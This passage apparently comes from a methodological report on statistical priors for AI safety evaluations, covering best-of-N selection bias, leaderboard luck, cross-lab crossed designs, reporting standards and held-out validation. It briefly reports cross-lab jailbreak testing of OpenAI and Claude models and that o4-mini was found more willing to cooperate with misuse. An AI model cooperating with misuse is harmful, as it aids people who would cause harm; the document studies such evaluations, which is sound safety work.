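If all the earlier results were the best of 27 with ρ at 0.56, a prior built from them would be centred on 6.7% instead of 10%, however many models it included. Suppose a new model, tested once without selection, fails 15 of 100 tests. With τ at 0.2, an unbiased prior gives an estimate of 11.5%, and the biased one gives 8.8%, which is under a 10% limit. With τ at 0.5, the estimates are 13.6% and 12.4%.

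Selection also makes τ look smaller, as publication bias does. The best of 27 scores varies by chance about a fifth less than a single score does, so a meta-analysis would estimate a true τ of 0.2 as close to zero. The new model's own result would then hardly affect the estimate for that model.

If the variants truly differ in safety, part of the winner's advantage is real and the bias is smaller. The bias can be larger if the developer uses the test to improve the variants as well as to choose among them. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* that in that case the winner's score may not predict its performance on fresh data.

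Public leaderboards have tried to limit selective reporting. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes how the Open LLM Leaderboard, whose second version tested 4,576 models on six benchmarks, made every submitted result public and permanent. This stops a developer from withdrawing a bad score, but not from testing variants privately and submitting the best.

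### When only the leaders appear

Picking the highest score from a list introduces an upward bias, even when nobody has hidden any results. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimate that luck added between 0.09 and 3.86 percentage points to the leading scores on 14 benchmarks. Their estimate for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, is 0.9 points. The top score on that benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, seven of them by less than 0.9 points.

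Yang and Chen found that 391 of 394 leads between neighbouring models on the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard were too small to count as statistical evidence, even without hidden variants. This is a serious problem for deciding which model is better, but it matters less for a prior, which uses the models' scores and standard errors, not their order.

Leaving out the other models does more harm. If true log odds of failure follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation (τ) of 0.5, the safest tenth of models average 0.9 below the overall mean, with a standard deviation of only 0.2. A prior built from those models would suit another very safe model, but for an ordinary new model it would be too optimistic and much too narrow.

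An analyst who wants to fit a trend or a drift term also needs to know how scores changed over time, which a list of current leaders doesn't show. Long (2026), in *Bayesian Inference and Decision Audits for Public Archives of Frontier AI Evaluations*, constructed a final leaderboard of 1,000 systems that two different histories could have produced. Scores would come within 0.05 of their ceiling after 23 units of time under one history and after 75 under the other. Saving every earlier version of a leaderboard would help analysts tell such histories apart.

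It is less clear how much repeated snapshots help in practice. Long's *Bayesian Frontier-Evaluation Testing Under Repeated Top-k Reporting* reports simulations in which a model that used repeated snapshots of the leaders was correct on a yes-or-no question about timing in 219 of 225 cases. In a matched comparison, a model that used only the final snapshot did equally well on that question. The intervals for when progress would level off were still unreliable.

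### Separating labs from models

Even with complete and honest records, an analyst can separate labs from models only if some models have results from more than one lab. Suppose Lab 1 made model A and Lab 2 made model B, and both labs give both models the same items:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Lab 1 | 5.0% | 9.6% |
| Lab 2 | 9.6% | 17.6% |

If each lab published only its own model's failure rate, a reader would see 5.0% and 17.6%, a gap of 1.4 in log odds. The full table shows that half of the gap comes from the models and half from Lab 2's tendency to report higher rates. Statisticians call this a crossed design, because every lab tests every model. The corresponding model includes the two lab terms described earlier:

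logit(p) = β + model + lab + (model and lab) + item.

If Lab 2 had found a rate of 30% for model B, the analysis would need the term for model and lab together. Each lab has to repeat its tests, or use many items, to distinguish such a result from chance.

The number of labs limits how precisely the design can measure the spread between labs. With five labs, the relative error would be about 35% by the formula given earlier for estimating τ from k groups, however many models they tested. Not every lab has to test every model, as long as all of them test the same two or three.

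The labs also have to decide what to hold constant. If they share the judge, the scaffold and the number of attempts, the lab term measures only the remaining differences in how they ran the test. If each lab uses its usual methods on the shared items, the term measures how much published results differ between labs, which is what a prior for published results needs. The labs could then exchange saved outputs and score them with each other's judges. That would separate the judge's effect from the other differences between labs without rerunning the tested models.

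Batzner and colleagues tried a small part of this with ordinary benchmarks. They reran three models on 14 benchmarks and compared the scores, item by item, with those released by Stanford's HELM project. On one benchmark of factual questions, about 92% of the item scores matched. On another, the scores couldn't be compared because the same instructions had selected different examples. On a third, one model's official outputs were empty and scored zero, while the rerun gave real answers. These differences arose even with a published procedure, so results from labs using separate private procedures will probably differ more.

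OpenAI and Anthropic came closer in 2025, when each ran its internal safety evaluations on the other's public models. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and reported the results alongside those of four of its own models. Both companies tested the same models, but each used its own test items. Readers can therefore compare models within one company's tests, but they can't tell whether the two companies would report the same failure rate on the same test.

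The results for OpenAI's o4-mini illustrate the difficulty. In OpenAI's tests, it resisted jailbreaks better than the Claude models did. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that in Anthropic's tests, o4-mini was more willing than OpenAI's o3 to cooperate with misuse. Both findings may be right, since the tests and the comparisons differ, but unless both labs use some of the same test items, nobody can tell how much of the contrast comes from which lab ran the tests.

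OpenAI warned against treating its results as exact comparisons. In one test, it gave Claude prompts that people had developed to attack particular OpenAI models, which may miss weaknesses specific to Claude. The automated grader also made mistakes, and once OpenAI allowed for them, the Claude models did about as well as o3 in one jailbreak scenario. OpenAI concluded that more standard testing software would make later exercises easier, and named the British and American institutes as bodies that could help.

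Those institutes have worked together, but their joint assessment of Kimi K3, described earlier, gave a single count for each test, such as one success in ten attempts at the simulated network attack. Readers cannot tell from a pooled count whether the two institutes would have obtained different results separately. Two separate counts from the same items would be more useful for estimating a lab term than one larger joint count.

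### A minimum record

A record that could feed a prior would need at least the following:

| Information | What the analyst uses it for |
|---|---|
| Exact model version, test date and active safeguards | Grouping models and fitting a trend |
| Definition of a failure and of the tasks the test represents | Checking that results share an estimand |
| A code for each item, with its failures and attempts | Calculating s, adjusting for difficulty and converting between numbers of attempts |
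| Scaffold, tools, token limit and output settings | Explaining differences between labs |
| Judge, its instructions and a sample of human labels for each model | Correcting for judge error |
| Who ran the test and who made the model | Separating labs from models |
| Tests planned, variants tested and the rule for choosing one | Estimating the bias from selection |

Huang asks anyone comparing two agents on a leaderboard for much of the same information: the configuration tested, the estimand, the source of the labels and how uncertainty was calculated. The token limit needs particular care. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) notes that many evaluations allow only one restrictive budget, so a low score may reflect the budget rather than what the model can do. In a test of dangerous capabilities, a budget that is too low can make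 a model look safer than it is.

The last row is the hardest to verify. Yang and Chen suggest that leaderboards ask for the number of candidates and for evidence that the developer fixed the list before seeing any scores. They add that a declared number proves little by itself. A fresh test of the chosen variant would avoid the problem, because its result does not depend on how many others the developer tried.

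Labs have good reason not to publish the items, since some safety tests contain dangerous material and a developer could train a model on any test that became public. But the records can omit the text. The format from Batzner and colleagues includes a code calculated from each item's content, so analysts could match items across labs using the codes alone. A trusted reviewer would still have to inspect the items to confirm that they test what the lab says they do.

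### Testing a prior on held-out models

A prior built from such records might still predict badly, so the analyst needs to test it on models that weren't used to build it. The analyst fixes the prior, waits for new models, and splits each one's results into a small sample, which stands in for a sparse evaluation, and a large remainder. The analyst then uses the small sample to predict the number of failures in the remainder, once with the informative prior and once with a flat one.

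Suppose the informative prior has a mean of 5% and an effective sample size of 100, and a new model fails 2 of its first 20 tests. The table shows the probability of two possible results in the next 200 tests under each prior, after updating on the first 20.

| Failures in the next 200 tests | Informative prior | Flat prior |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.8% | 2.0% |
| 24 | 0.7% | 2.7% |

The informative prior gives 10 failures almost four times as much probability as the other prior does, but gives 24 failures just over a quarter as much. Because the result from one model is weak evidence about which prior is better, the analyst takes the logarithm of the probability each prior gave to the observed result and adds these up over many models. The prior with the higher total has predicted better. That prior should also predict better than simple alternatives, such as assuming that a new model will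 fail as often as its predecessor.

The intervals need a separate check, because a prior can improve the average prediction and still be overconfident. With 20 held-out models, 95% intervals should miss about one result. If their true coverage were only 80%, the chance of seeing one miss or none would be 7%, so 20 models are enough to detect serious overconfidence. Twenty models from one family would be less informative, since their errors tend to be correlated.

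The analyst should choose held-out data to match how the prior will be used. Holding out random items from known models tests only whether the prior can fill gaps in old data. To test a prior for new models, the analyst has to hold out whole models, especially later ones. If one lab wants to use other labs' results in its prior, the analyst also has to hold out all the results from one lab.

Attempts to correct benchmark results for selection have both succeeded and failed. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues chose the leading model on half of each benchmark's tasks and measured it again on the other half. Their correction for luck reduced the average error in the leader's score from 2.38 percentage points to 0.73. Long tested a statistical model of public leaderboard histories, which allowed for selective reporting, against pass marks set in advance. The model failed to recover known answers from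 simulated data, predicted the real archives poorly and gave unreliable intervals, so Long rejected the stronger claims based on it.

The held-out results must also be free of the selection that affected the earlier ones. If developers publish only the best of many variants both before and after the analyst fixes the prior, a biased prior will predict the biased results well. The test therefore needs models whose results an independent evaluator has promised to publish, whatever they are.
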